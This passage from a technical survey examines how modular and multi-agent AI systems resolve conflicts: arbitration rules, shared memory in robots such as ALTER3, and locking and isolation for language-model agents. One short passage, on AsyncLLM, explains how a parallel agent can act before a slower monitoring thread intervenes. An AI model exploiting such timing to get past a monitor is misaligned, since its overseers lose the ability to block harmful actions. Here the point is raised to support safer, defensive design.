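- A module that can run now passes a share of its activation to modules it would enable, and one that can't run yet passes a share back to modules that could enable it. "Pick up board" and "sand board" therefore raise each other.
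- Every module lowers those that would undo its conditions. "Sand board" lowers "put down board".

The network then selects the module with the highest activation among those that can run and exceed a threshold, breaking ties at random. The selected module's activation then returns to zero. In the example, the agent picks up the board, and "sand board" can now run with much of its activation already built up.

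Five global settings shape the result: the threshold, the influence of goals, the influence of observations, the sensitivity to conflicts between goals, and how much past activation carries over. A higher threshold gives activation more time to spread, so the agent looks further ahead but reacts more slowly. Carrying over more activation keeps the agent on its current plan and makes it slower to respond to changes.

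Maes found these settings hard to choose because each one affected the others. A network could also reach a deadlock, in which no module had enough activation to run and the levels stopped changing, or it could keep selecting the same modules without making progress. She added a second network of nine modules that monitored the first and adjusted its settings. In a deadlock, for example, it lowered the threshold.

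Maes reports that the second network settled on satisfactory settings each time, even from random starting values. But she judged success by whether the second network stopped intervening, so the test relied on that network's own criteria. Repeated runs of the same application could also end with different settings, so a builder who wants to know why a module won needs the settings in use at the time.

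Tyrrell (1994) independently tested Maes's mechanism in a detailed simulation of an animal's life and concluded that central parts of its design kept it from coping well with problems like those in the simulation.

### Hierarchy and sequence

Tyrrell's simulation was also used to challenge parallel selection more broadly. The agent is a small animal that must find food and water, escape predators, avoid hazards, keep clean, sleep safely and mate, and its score is the number of times it mates in its life. Tyrrell preferred the Extended Rosenblatt and Payton architecture (ERP), in which every element evaluates its relevance all the time and nothing is decided until all the recommendations reach the level of individual actions. This allows compromises, since an action that serves two goals moderately well can beat one that serves a single goal best.

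Tyrrell's version treated the strongest support for an action and the strongest opposition to it separately, which worked significantly better than simply adding up the recommendations. The choice of formula can matter as much as the weights. Another researcher, Humphrys, favoured the action whose lowest rating from any module is highest. Applied to the raw votes in the steering example, that rule picks soft left, whose lowest vote is only −0.2. Different rules and weights have now produced three different turns from the same votes.

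Bryson argued in *Hierarchy and Sequence vs. Full Parallelism in Action Selection* that such a design considers too much at once. In her alternative, Edmund, modules still sense and keep their own state in parallel, but a separate mechanism decides when each may act. On every cycle, it checks a short list of drives in order of priority. For the animal, fleeing predators comes first, then mating, then going home at dusk. The first drive whose trigger applies performs one small action from its plan, and the cycle starts again. A plan may contain a fixed sequence of actions or another ranked list, and the mechanism ignores the branches it isn't following. Some drives, such as looking around for predators, are skipped for at least five cycles after they act, so that lower-ranked drives can act.

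Bryson compared the two designs in Tyrrell's standard world and three variants, then repeated the test with much less food. The table gives the average number of matings:

| World | Edmund | ERP | Edmund, scarce food | ERP, scarce food |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 9.12 | 8.09 | 8.17 | 4.77 |
| Variant 1: altered visibility | 4.02 | 3.61 | 3.56 | 2.46 |
| Variant 2: poorer navigation | 9.67 | 8.16 | 10.79 | 4.56 |
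| Variant 3: altered movement and energy use | 11.23 | 13.38 | 10.74 | 12.53 |

With either food supply, Edmund did significantly better than ERP in three of the four worlds and significantly worse in variant 3. Across all four worlds with normal food, its overall lead was not significant. Edmund was also simpler. It had 26 thresholds to set, while ERP had 264 weights, though 189 of them were 1 or −1. Bryson's central claim is that designing the agent is the hard part, so a design that ignores some information can do better because people can get it right. When she saw that her animal kept dying because it froze in front of cats, she fixed it by adding one condition to the plan.

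Tuning explains part of the result. Bryson chose six of Edmund's thresholds by running 4,400 trials with random values and retesting the best sets, which improved Edmund's mean score by 25%. Edmund led by only 11 to 19% in the three worlds it won with normal food. Its lead in the same worlds was 45 to 137% when food was scarce, which is harder to explain by tuning.

Bryson was answering an objection from Maes and others that a hierarchy creates bottlenecks, because an agent that must pass every decision through one structure responds in stages and misses what happens outside the branch it is following. Edmund reduces this problem by returning to the top of its list after every small action, so a predator can interrupt mating within one cycle. This depends on the actions being short. If one action were a 30-second language-model call, an urgent drive could wait 30 seconds unless another module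 could interrupt the call. Variant 3 also shows that ignoring information can hurt performance, since Edmund still lost there after Bryson changed its plan in response to earlier losses.

The experiments support a more structured way of choosing between parallel modules. They are not evidence against parallelism itself, because Edmund's modules also run in parallel. Edmund is less decentralised, however, because its selection mechanism controls when each module acts, which makes it close to a central controller. Bryson's *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* compares several traditions of agent design and again recommends hierarchical selection for setting priorities when modules conflict.

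### Switching a module off

A builder who can't find a good rule for resolving a conflict between two modules may disable one of them. This removes the conflict, but also everything else the module did. In the steering example, goal seeking has a weight of only 0.1 in the first set, but if the builder switches it off and keeps the other weights in the same proportion, the vehicle turns hard right instead of hard left.

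On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated Volvo test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group (ATG) struck and killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Both ATG's automated driving system and Volvo's built-in emergency braking system could brake on their own. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigation report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the Volvo system switched off automatically whenever ATG's system was driving, so its emergency braking was unavailable.

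Volvo and ATG gave two reasons for disabling one of the systems. The systems' radars used the same frequencies and would probably have misread each other's signals. The car's brake module was also not designed to assign priority if both systems sent it braking commands. The second reason is a command conflict of the kind this section describes, and disabling one system avoided it.

ATG's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before impact but never classified her correctly. It recognised an emergency with 1.2 seconds left, then held back braking for one second. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains that ATG designed this delay because it feared false alarms would cause extreme manoeuvres. After the delay, the system would brake hard only if braking within its limit, 0.71 times the acceleration due to gravity, could still prevent the collision. Braking could not prevent it,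 so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car was travelling at 39 miles per hour when it hit her.

Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded, using 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements. The car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 miles per hour before impact in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. In a separate track test by Thatcham Research, a standard car of the same model avoided a crash dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it. The NTSB concluded that the built-in system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe.

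It gave the probable cause of the crash as the operator's failure to watch the road because her phone distracted her, and listed ATG's poor safety procedures among the contributing factors. It did not conclude that the missing priority rule caused the crash. It found that switching off the Volvo system without replacing its full capabilities "removed a layer of safety redundancy". A priority rule alone would not have solved the problem, because the radars would still have interfered with each other.

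When ATG resumed testing in December 2018, both systems stayed active. ATG had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo to set which system would prevail, depending on the circumstances, when both commanded emergency braking. A simpler rule would always pass on the harder braking command, as DAMN's speed arbiter takes the lowest limit, but then a false alarm in either system would brake the car.

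Disabling a module is reasonable if something else covers all of its functions. The three-layer designs that Gat favours routinely switch behaviours on and off. A middle layer, called the sequencer, selects the active behaviour, and each behaviour must be able to detect its own failures so that the sequencer can select another. Before switching a module off permanently, a builder should list what it does that no other module does. In Tempe, that list would have included braking to lessen the impact of an unavoidable collision.

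### Comparing the rules

| Rule | When it fits | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed priority | There are few modules, and the highest-ranked ones are usually silent | A busy high-ranked module shuts out the others, or modules suppress one another in a loop | One goal never advances, or the result changes with the timing of messages |
| Weighted voting | Several commands are acceptable and compromise is useful | Other modules outvote a safety module, or two commands nearly tie | The agent does something a safety module scored near −1, or switches back and forth |
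| Lowest limit | A lower value always satisfies every constraint, as with most speed or spending limits | One module reports a limit that is too low | The agent slows or stops for no visible reason |
| Spreading activation | Goals change often and the builder can list each module's conditions and effects | The settings suit the task badly | No module runs, or the same few run again and again without progress |
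| Hierarchy and sequence | There are many goals, and every action is short | The agent ignores useful information, or a long action delays an urgent one | The agent misses opportunities or reacts late |
| Switching a module off | Another module covers everything it did | The agent loses a function that nobody replaced | Nothing shows until the agent needs that function |

Builders can combine these rules, and can often tell from the output which ones to use. An agent that makes payments could take the lowest of several spending limits, give a fraud check a veto, and let the remaining modules vote on which supplier to use. Several of the failures in the table can't be detected from the winning command alone, so the audit record must also include the losing commands and the weights.

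## Coordinating through messages and shared memory

Some agents have no explicit rule for settling conflicts. Each module reads a shared memory, exchanges messages with the others and decides independently whether to act. One module's choice still prevails over another's, so these agents have priorities. But the priorities are harder to find because nobody has written them down as a ranking or a set of weights.

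### Blackboards and the Society of Mind

The idea goes back to blackboard systems, starting with Hearsay-II, a speech recogniser from the 1970s. Corkill's *Blackboard Systems* compares the design to specialists gathered around a blackboard, each adding something when the work so far makes it possible. The specialists are modules, and the blackboard is a database of inputs and partial solutions. Each module registers the kinds of change it responds to. When such a change occurs, the module estimates what it could contribute and the resources it would need, and a separate control component picks the module that runs next.

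Corkill considers the control component essential. If all the specialists rushed to the board, they would have to take turns with a single piece of chalk, but this "favors the swiftest rather than the most appropriate specialist". He does not count programs that only share a database as a blackboard system.

The other ancestor is Marvin Minsky's theory of the mind as a society of very simple processes, which he called agents. *Examining the Society of Mind* (Singh, 2003) describes several ways this society handles conflict. Suppressors block harmful actions, and censors block the mental activity that leads to them. A "B-brain" watches another part of the mind for problems such as endless loops, without having to understand what that part is working on. When two agents disagree, a manager can bring in a third with a different view of the problem. Minsky's own definition, which Nygren reproduces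 in *Glossary of Terms*, gives a harsher rule. The longer an agent's subordinates stay in conflict, the weaker that agent becomes against its rivals, until others take control.

Two language-model blackboards from 2025 also keep a central component. *LLM-based Multi-Agent Blackboard System for Information Discovery in Data Science* (Salemi, Parmar and colleagues, 2025) describes one that answers questions from large collections of files. A main agent posts a request without naming a recipient, and helpers decide whether to reply. Most helpers look after one group of files each. Their replies go to a second board that only the main agent can read, so the helpers can't influence one another. The system's success rate was 13% to 57% higher, in relative terms, than that of the best alternative tested. The alternatives included a controller that assigned tasks to helpers. This is good evidence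 for letting modules volunteer, but it doesn't show that a system can do without a decision-maker, because the main agent alone chose which replies to use and wrote the final answer.

In *Exploring Advanced LLM Multi-Agent Systems Based on Blackboard Architecture* (Han and Zhang, 2025), every agent can read the whole shared board, and a language model selects which agents contribute in each round. One agent looks for contradictory messages and has the agents that wrote them discuss the conflict. Even so, the agents did not reliably agree. After up to four rounds, all of them agreed on 89.8% of general-knowledge questions, 52.5% of hard science questions and 29.4% of mathematics problems. Han and Zhang suggest that the agents usually reached a consensus, because one designated agent's answers were about as accurate as those chosen by a vote. The mathematics figure contradicts this, and the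 two methods can be equally accurate even when the agents disagree.

### The Concurrent Modular Agent

The Concurrent Modular Agent, the framework that Maruyama and colleagues used for their humanoid robot, drops the control component. Each module is an asynchronous Python function, meaning that it can pause, for example while it waits for a language model's reply, and let the others continue. Modules share no internal variables. Each can do four things:

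1. interact with the outside world, for example by reading a camera or speaking
2. retrieve text from the shared memory
3. save text to the shared memory
4. send a text message directly to another module

The shared memory is a vector database. When a module saves a text, the software converts it into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. To retrieve records, a module submits a query, and the database returns those whose embeddings are closest to the query's. Some modules instead read a fixed number of the latest records.

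A direct message can start or stop the receiving module, trigger one of its functions or change how it works. Maruyama and colleagues took this idea from subsumption. A suppressing wire in Brooks's robot always replaces the messages it overrides, but the effect of a direct message depends on how the receiver interprets it.

Maruyama and colleagues present the framework as a practical realization of Minsky's theory. It departs from the theory in at least one respect, because its modules communicate in ordinary sentences, while Minsky thought his agents too simple to share a language. They do not describe any component that checks whether two modules are relying on contradictory records.

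### An action in Plantbot

Plantbot is a potted plant on a tracked robot base, with a camera, a microphone, a speaker and a soil sensor. Masumori, Maruyama and colleagues (2025), in *Plantbot*, describe the original version, in which a central chat module received reports from the other modules and passed its conclusions on. One of their recorded examples begins with the robot standing still, because its action module has decided to stay put during a conversation:

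1. The sensor module reports that the soil is dry.
2. The chat module says that the plant is thirsty and asks someone to water it.
3. The first action module, which chooses between moving and stopping, decides to move to "absorb more moisture".
4. The second action module turns that decision into motor commands. If an obstacle is close, it steers around it automatically.

The soil reading did lead to an action, but the robot asked a person for water and then decided to move, which could have taken it away from that person. This resembles Abby's case, in which she promised a pickaxe and went exploring, although here the action module had access to the chat module's words.

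In another example, the action module first stays still because the conversation is continuing. The vision module then reports two people, the chat module greets them, and the action module decides to move closer for the same reason it had stayed still. Masumori and colleagues regard such changes as signs of distributed coordination, not as inconsistencies. The vision module's report could justify the change, but nobody could have predicted it from a stated rule, because the same reason supported both choices. The modules ran on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4V, so these examples are weak evidence about how current models would behave.

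Maruyama and colleagues later rebuilt Plantbot around the shared memory. In the new version, the soil module saves "The soil is dry" as a record. The action module queries the memory, decides whether to act, then saves its instruction and sends it to the motor module. The chat module only handles conversation, and it queries the memory separately. Other modules add free-form thoughts, or prune and summarise old records.

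This removes a bottleneck, since a report can reach the action module even if the chat module ignores it. It also removes the original version's link between speech and movement, in which the action module responded to what the chat module had just said. In the rebuilt version, the two modules agree only if their queries return compatible records and the modules interpret those records in compatible ways. The public exhibitions of 2024 and 2025 used the original version, and Maruyama and colleagues report no results for the new one.

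### ALTER3 in Venice

Their main trial used ALTER3, a humanoid robot with 43 air-powered actuators, and ran for about 14 hours at the 2025 Venice Architecture Biennale. The robot was part of an installation about whether such a robot could become self-aware, according to La Biennale di Venezia's *Am I a Strange Loop?* (2025). Visitors could talk to the robot freely. When nobody was talking to it, it adjusted its own prompts and looked at its hands.

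The modules form three layers. The lowest handles movement, sound and images. Language-model modules in the middle layer hold conversations, describe images, predict what might happen next and state the robot's goals. Three of them, called Magi A, B and C, exchange messages so that the robot does more than react to its surroundings. One published Magi prompt instructs the module to give opinions on what to do and assigns it a "very dark and pessimistic" personality.

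Three modules change or summarise what the others work with:

- The meta system report describes the state of the whole system, using 30 memories, the modules' prompts, an image and data on computer load.
- The prompt modifier uses that report to rewrite the prompts of important modules. Maruyama and colleagues added it because a model with a fixed prompt tends to give similar answers even when its inputs change.
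- The memory cleaner reads 20 memories at a time and deletes those it judges unnecessary, so that the database does not overflow.

Several modules also switch themselves on or off, using a language model to judge whether the robot currently needs them. The prompt for each module contains its instructions and the robot's memories.

Maruyama and colleagues recorded when each module produced output. Some ran throughout, while others started and stopped at different times without a scheduler. This shows that the software can run for many hours and change its pattern of activity. They did not count how often modules issued incompatible commands or relied on contradictory records. They also did not run the same modules under a central controller, or without the report and the prompt modifier, so the study can't show whether the lack of a central controller, the report or the prompt modifier made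 the robot more coherent.

### Where priority sits

Prompts are the most visible source of priority. In the original Plantbot, the first action module had a prompt to suppress redundant movement commands, and the robot stayed still significantly more often than it moved. In ALTER3, the activation prompt determines which modules take part. The prompt modifier can change these priorities during a run, using the meta system report. An error in the report can therefore reach many modules through their prompts, so the report has some of a controller's influence even though it contains no commands.

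Retrieval also affects how much influence each module has, though less obviously. ALTER3's summariser reads the ten latest memories. Suppose the modules save 20 memories a minute, ten of them from the module that describes images. Ten memories then cover about 30 seconds, so a module that saves one a minute appears in only half of the summariser's readings. If the image module doubles its output, the total rises to 30 a minute, ten memories cover about 20 seconds, and the module that saves one a minute appears in only a third of the readings. Its influence has fallen although nobody changed its prompt or its importance. The summariser also saves its summary as a new memory, so whatever it included may be read again.

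Retrieval by meaning has a different bias. The records "The soil is dry" and "The soil is no longer dry" are both close in meaning to a query about water. Unless the software also considers when each was written, it may return the older one first, and the module then acts on a stale read.

The order in which modules write affects each kind of data differently. A new record in the vector database does not erase older ones, so the database can hold contradictory records. A module that reads only the latest records, however, will always see the last one written. A prompt has only one current version, so each rewrite replaces the one before it. Maruyama and colleagues give no rule for what happens if two modules send incompatible motor commands. Unless the motor software has its own rule, the result may depend on which command arrives later.

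A builder can find these priorities by asking, for each module, what can change its prompt, which records it reads and what can switch it off. For ALTER3, the answers suggest a hierarchy with the meta system report near the top, but the strength of that hierarchy varies with what the language models write.

### Coherence and transparency

Maruyama and colleagues claim that shared memory and the meta system reports kept ALTER3 coherent over long periods. Their plot of module activity can't establish this, because it shows when modules produced output, not whether the outputs agreed. In the text they quote, Magi B suggested juggling flaming torches, and the suggestion later appeared in the robot's autobiography along with a calculated risk of "73 percent spectacle, 27 percent chaos". This shows that text passed from one module to another, but none of the listed modules calculates risks, so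 the language model probably generated the figures without calculating them.

Modules can agree with one another and still be wrong. *Project Sid* gives the example of an agent that answers "a bagel" when asked what it is eating, although it is eating nothing. The answer enters its later prompts, and the agent stops looking for food because it believes it has some. A shared memory can spread such a mistake to every module that reads it, and the agent may look more coherent as a result.

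Plantbot was rebuilt around shared memory partly to make it more transparent. This helps to some extent, because every record is in plain language that a person can read. But to explain an action, an inspector also needs the prompt the module had at that moment, the records it retrieved and the messages it received. In the original Plantbot, by contrast, an inspector could find most of the inputs behind a decision in the chat module.

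The problem gets worse when modules change prompts and delete memories. Suppose a visitor asks ALTER3 to stop waving, and the conversation module saves the request. While that record exists, the module that states the robot's goals stays off. The memory cleaner then deletes the record, and the prompt modifier rewrites that module's prompt to encourage livelier gestures. The module switches itself back on, and the robot waves.

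That evening, an inspector finds no trace of the request in the database. The conversation module may never have saved it, the memory cleaner may have deleted it, or the activation check may have read it and rated it unimportant. Each fault would need a different repair. The current prompt may not show what happened either, because the prompt modifier could have rewritten it again since the robot waved.

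ALTER3 keeps a timestamped log for each module, from which an inspector could recover part of this. Maruyama and colleagues don't specify what the logs contain. If the logs contain complete outputs, the inspector can find each new prompt in the prompt modifier's log and the identifiers of deleted records in the memory cleaner's log. The deleted text may still be in the log of the module that wrote it, but the inspector would need a way to match it to its identifier. The records that a module retrieved are inputs, so a log of outputs wouldn't include them.

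### Routing decisions through one module

*Project Sid* puts more of its priorities in one module, the Cognitive Controller. The controller bases its decisions on only part of the shared store, and the designers choose which part. To make an agent sociable, for example, they ensure that social information always reaches the controller. The controller then broadcasts its decisions, which strongly condition the modules that produce speech.

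Altera.AL justifies this by arguing that incoherence grows exponentially with the number of independent outputs. As an illustration, suppose each output independently has a 90% chance of fitting the agent's plan. Two outputs would then both fit 81% of the time, but ten would all fit only 35% of the time. A shared decision helps by making the outputs depend on one another.

Comparing Altera.AL's full agent with its simplified baseline doesn't show how much the controller helps, because the baseline also had the controller, along with memory and the module that carries out actions. The controller also doesn't remove every conflict in time. If Bob asks for a pickaxe before the controller has made a new decision, Abby's speech module may answer based on the previous one. The agent is still easier to inspect than ALTER3, because the selected information and the broadcast decision are obvious places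 to start.

### Several threads of reasoning in one model

AsyncLLM, the 2026 framework from Yakushev and colleagues, runs the modules as parallel threads of one language model. As the model reads and writes text, it stores intermediate results in a cache, which AsyncLLM divides into blocks. Each thread writes to one block at a time and has a "view", which lists the blocks that thread can read.

In one example, one thread reasons about a problem while another summarises the progress for the user. The summarising thread can read the reasoning as it appears, without searching a database or waiting for a message. The reasoning thread can't read the summary, so any promise made to the user there won't reach it. The developer has therefore set a priority just by choosing what each thread can read, since the reasoning can influence the summary but not the other way round.

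When two threads write while reading each other's blocks, the resulting memory state is not equivalent to any the model could have reached in sequence. Yakushev and colleagues found that the models could still work with this state, and they leave synchronisation to the developer, who can use locks to stop two threads from garbling a shared report. A lock keeps the text intact but does not determine which thread is right if their contributions disagree.

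The framework was tested on 34 tasks of finding faults in streams of system logs. With the larger of two models, the parallel agent solved 19 tasks and a sequential agent solved 21. The parallel agent needed fewer than half as many model steps and answered after seeing 55% of the log on average, while the sequential agent read all of it. Both agents' prompts included an extra paragraph telling them to concentrate on resource problems and keep their reasoning short. Without it, the larger model spent so long on unrelated issues that it fell behind the logs, and accuracy dropped below 10%. Here too, the priorities came largely from the prompt. The tests measured accuracy and speed but did not measure conflicts between threads.

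Yakushev and colleagues warn that a parallel agent may carry out a harmful action before a slower monitoring thread can intervene. If the action takes half a second and the check takes three seconds, the check can only detect the harm after it has happened. A builder who wants the monitor to be able to block actions must add an explicit priority rule that makes them wait for the check.

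## Ordering access to shared state

An arbiter can decide which command reaches a motor, but it can't help a module that has planned around an out-of-date value. Handling that requires controlling the order in which reads and writes take effect. The usual standard is serializability, under which the outcome must match one that the same modules could have produced by running one after another in some order. Lyu and colleagues apply this standard to peer agents. They require every read to return what the agent would have seen at its place in that order, and every object to end in the state that order would have produced.

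Serializability is useful to a builder who has tested each module alone. If each module works correctly from any sensible starting state, every serial order gives an acceptable result, and so does every run equivalent to a serial one. But serializability does not specify the order, so five modules can run in any of 120 orders.

Comparing a run with every possible order would take too long, so databases check for the loops of arrows described earlier. A run without a loop is serializable, but a run with one can be too, for example when both tasks happen to write the same values.

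### Taking turns and dividing the writes

Running one module at a time guarantees a serial outcome and works on any system, including a live cluster that nobody can copy, but it eliminates all parallelism. That is acceptable for two agents repairing servers, but not for an agent that has to listen while it thinks.

Yang and colleagues describe a compromise in which modules work in rounds, and none starts the next round until all have finished the current one. Each round takes as long as its slowest module. If four modules need 5 seconds and a fifth needs a minute, the four spend 55 seconds of every minute waiting. Modules in the same round can still overwrite each other's changes.

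Giving each module its own data to write, the precaution described earlier, adds almost no overhead and also works on live systems. Letta, a framework in which several agents can share a block of memory, recommends it in its documentation. Khan tested a system without this precaution by having four agents add their next step to one shared plan at the same time. Over six rounds, 18 of the 24 additions disappeared without an error.

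Dividing the writes among modules does not protect reads, as the server-cluster case showed. It also requires the builder to know in advance what each module will change, but a language model often finds out what it needs to change only partway through a task. *Claim Plane* (2026) proposes that each coding agent declare its intended changes before making them, so a control program can refuse incompatible claims early. This helps only as far as the agents can predict their own changes.

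### Separate copies, merged later

Coding agents often avoid conflicts while they work by each editing a separate copy of the code. With the version-control program Git, each agent gets a worktree (its own working folder and branch), and someone merges the branches at the end. According to *Spec-Driven Development for Agentic Software Engineering* (2026), conflicts that would have silently corrupted the work now appear at merge time, when standard tools can detect them. Yang and colleagues cite a system, CAID, that succeeded on 63.3% of tasks with separate copies and 55.5% with a shared workspace. A single agent reached 57.2%, so adding agents helped only when they had separate copies.

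*Asymmetric Repository Lineage Modeling and Verifier-Guided Coordination in Concurrent AI Coding Agents* (2026) replayed 5,936 merges of overlapping changes by AI agents, and 21.1% produced conflicts in the text. In a smaller sample, keeping the later change matched the project's own solution for about half of the conflicting passages. For 23.8% of the passages, the project's solution matched neither change alone nor both combined.

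A merge without a textual conflict can also be wrong. In an example from Yang and colleagues, one agent renames a function while another writes code in a different file that calls it by its old name. Git merges both changes without a warning, and the program breaks. A test would probably catch this, but it may miss two changes that both run but make incompatible assumptions.

Merging the changes with a language model instead of Git helps somewhat. Mediratta and colleagues report two sets of results for Claude Opus 4.8. When each agent knew that the other existed, using a model raised the pass rate from 18% to 26% in one set and from 49% to 57% in the other. When the agents did not know about each other, the gain was two percentage points in one set and zero in the other.

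Prose is harder to merge than code, because an agent may rewrite or reorganise a whole page. Escriva's *Agent Swarms are a Distributed Systems Problem* describes a wiki that a group of agents maintains for the database company Chroma. An early version used Git, and Escriva examined eight cases in which an agent abandoned an edit. In three cases the agent gave up after repeated conflicts, and in four because the page had changed since the agent last read it. Only one agent had a good reason to give up, since the page already contained the information.

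Some data types merge automatically because their changes, such as adding entries to a set, give the same result in any order. Yang and colleagues point out that the merged copies can agree and still be wrong. If two modules each add a meeting at 3 p.m., the merged calendar contains both and the user is double-booked.

None of this works for a running cluster, a payment service or a physical robot, because these can't be copied. Separate worktrees don't fully isolate coding agents either, since they may still share databases, network ports and outside services.

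### Locks held to the end

Two-phase locking prevents conflicts while modules are running, and the result is always serializable. A module takes a shared lock on anything it reads and an exclusive lock on anything it writes, and it keeps every lock until it finishes. Several modules can hold a shared lock on the same item, but an exclusive lock shuts out all other modules.

Locking causes delays because modules hold locks while a model reasons. If a module reads a setting and then reasons for two minutes, no other module can change that setting during that time. Agents also tend to read widely at the start, so they lock many things they will never change.

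Locks can also cause a deadlock. If modules A and B both hold a shared lock on a file and both need to write to it, each waits for the other to release its lock, and the system has to abort one of them. In the server-cluster case, locking led to a deadlock after about 16 seconds, and one agent had to start again. The run took 53.1 seconds, longer than running the agents one at a time.

Locks can protect a live system, because the software that grants them can sit between the modules and that system. Aborting a module is harder, because its writes have already taken effect. The agent must then reverse them with compensating actions, such as cancelling a booking. Database researchers call a chain of steps with compensating actions a saga. To avoid a causal-cascade, the agent must also cancel any work that relied on the cancelled step.

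Chroma's current design keeps an aborted agent's work so that the agent doesn't have to redo it. Each agent takes an exclusive lock on a wiki page when it first reads it. If an older task needs a page that a younger task has locked, the system stops the younger task and releases its locks. If the older task holds the lock, the younger one waits. Because only younger tasks wait for older ones, they can't deadlock. The stopped agent's edits stay in place, and on its next attempt it reads them and continues.

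This saves reasoning, but other agents can see half-finished tasks. Escriva considers that acceptable for a wiki, where most edits are valid on their own. The same approach would be a poor choice for a task that charges a customer and then reserves a seat. An earlier version with shared locks for reading stopped agents more often, which fits the deadlock described above, because two agents could read a page together and then both try to write to it.

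Models are also bad at operating locks. Lin's *Scaling long-running autonomous coding* describes a trial at the coding-tool company Cursor in which agents of equal status had to lock a shared file before claiming tasks in it. They held locks too long, forgot to release them, or edited the file without locking it. Twenty agents slowed to the throughput of two or three. Lin's *Towards self-driving codebases* adds that more prompting didn't help. Software should therefore take and release the locks. This won't remove the waiting, because locking was slow even when software handled it in the tests by Lyu and colleagues.

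### Checking before commit

Optimistic control assumes that conflicts will be rare. Each module works without locks and keeps its changes in a private buffer, while the system records which values the module reads. When the module finishes, the system checks whether any of those values have since changed. If not, it commits the module's changes, making them final and visible to others all at once. Otherwise it discards them and the module starts again. This method also gives a serializable result.

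A database can repeat a discarded task in milliseconds, but a language model has to reason through it again. In the server-cluster case, optimistic control discarded about 32 seconds of one agent's work and took 63.7 seconds in total. Long tasks are more likely to fail the check and take longer to repeat.

On a live system, a module often can't hold all its changes in a buffer until its task is finished. An agent debugging a cluster, for example, has to apply a change to see whether it works. But many live systems, including Kubernetes, accept conditional writes, which take effect only if the object still has a given version number. This check covers only the object being written, so it doesn't detect changes to other objects the agent has read.

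The choice of condition determines whether safe actions are blocked along with unsafe ones. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (Zheng, Long and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that wants to promote a data snapshot that has passed validation. The snapshot's version number changes if someone updates an audit field, which leaves the promotion safe, but also if the validation later fails, which makes it unsafe. A version check blocks the promotion in both cases. A check of the actual requirement, that the snapshot's validation status is still "passed", blocks only the unsafe promotion.

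In tests on a PostgreSQL database, a version check blocked 80% of the actions that were still safe after harmless changes. A check that blocked on any change in the system stopped all of them, and a check of the declared requirements stopped none. All three prevented every unsafe write that the declared requirements covered, but the requirements check let through all five undeclared hazards. It is the most useful of the three if the builder can list what makes an action safe, but it does not protect against anything missing from the list.

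The check and the write must also happen as one step. When the software checked first and wrote afterwards, 45.5% of the scripted attempts were unsafe, the same share as with no check, because the test made its change between the two.

The version number should come from the software that served the read. When the model supplied it, 4.9% of decisions led to unsafe writes. In 43.7% of its proposals, one small model, Phi-4-mini, gave a different number from the one it had seen. If the model has seen version 17 but reports 18, and a harmful change then produces version 18, the check passes. Models that copied the number accurately rarely had this problem. When the software recorded the number, no model caused unsafe writes of this kind.

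### Levels of protection

Some systems don't need protection against every anomaly. Databases therefore offer isolation levels, each defined by the anomalies it rules out. Khan defines five levels for agents, and each includes the protection of the levels above it in this table:

| Level | Anomaly it adds protection against | How the software prevents it |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | None | It doesn't |
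| L1 | Stale-generation | It locks what an operation reads, or checks at commit that the values are still current |
| L2 | Causal-cascade | It tracks which operations relied on which, and cancels them together |
| L3 | Tool-effect reordering | It releases each effect only when all the earlier ones are complete |
| L4 | Phantom-tool | It fixes the tool's definition at the start, or checks at commit that the tool is unchanged |

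Khan chose this sequence, one of 24 possible for the four anomalies, partly for convenience and not by how much harm each anomaly does. For an agent that makes payments, the order of effects may matter more than anything else on the list.

L1 is stricter than serializability for the data it covers. Every value an operation has read must still be current when the operation commits, so the run must match the commit order. In the earlier example, booking the flight for the old date is part of a serializable run but would fail L1.

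Giving each operation a consistent snapshot of the data is not enough to reach L1, because the snapshot can go out of date while the model reasons. Ordinary snapshot isolation, as Khan implemented it, checks for this only when an operation writes something. In one test, an agent read a ticket, which another agent then revised. The first agent passed its decision along without writing to the shared memory, so the outdated snapshot was not detected. Serializable snapshot isolation also checks operations that only read.

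Khan proved with Verus, a program that checks proofs about software, that each method rules out its anomaly. The proofs apply to the methods as modelled. Khan also tested L1 with live language models. For L2, Khan took real sessions in which a supervisor model had retracted a plan after another agent had acted on it, and replayed them through the software. Without protection, work based on the retracted plan survived in all 120 sessions, whereas with L2 the software cancelled it every time. Khan tested L3 and L4 mainly with artificial schedules.

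#### Two failures in real software

The lost update in deer-flow, mentioned earlier, is an example of L0. The application's to-do list appears while the agent is working and vanishes when the run ends. A late step returns an update with an empty list, and LangGraph, the underlying framework, keeps only the last value by default, so the empty list replaces the earlier one without an error. This can happen even when the two writes aren't simultaneous, as long as the later step doesn't take the existing list into account.

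The remedy is a reducer, a function that combines an update with the existing value instead of replacing it. Khan proved that an append-only reducer never loses a contribution. In deer-flow, however, the reducer clashed with another component that defined the same list differently, and removing the reducer brought the original fault back. All components that use a piece of shared data have to agree on how to merge it.

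Tool-effect reordering also occurs in LangGraph. When a model requests several tool calls in one turn, LangGraph's ToolNode component starts them all at once, so their effects occur in the order the calls finish. Khan asked models to set up a database in five steps, the last of which switched on live traffic, and simulated how long each step took. When the steps ran at once and the last was the fastest, live traffic went to a database that did not exist yet. GPT-4o-mini requested several steps at once in all 30 trials, and the effects occurred out of order in 22. Llama 3.2 requested several steps at once in three trials, two of which went wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 always requested one step at a time and had no failures.

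The safety of this setup therefore depends on the model's usual behaviour, which could change with the next version. Making ToolNode run the calls in the requested order removed the fault. L3 also allows calls to run in parallel if the software can hold back their effects until the right moment. Many outside services act as soon as they receive a call, so calls to them have to run one at a time.

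### What prevention costs

Khan measured how often stale-generation occurs in three small workloads, using 100 sessions of each with GPT-4o:

- In edit-review, an editor and a reviewer both read a document before either writes to it. Stale-generation occurred in 100% of sessions, which the design guaranteed.
- In plan-execute, the executor acts on a plan that the planner has already written. The rate was 1%, because the design mostly prevents overlap.
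- In triage, three agents process a support ticket and their work sometimes overlaps. The rate was 35%.

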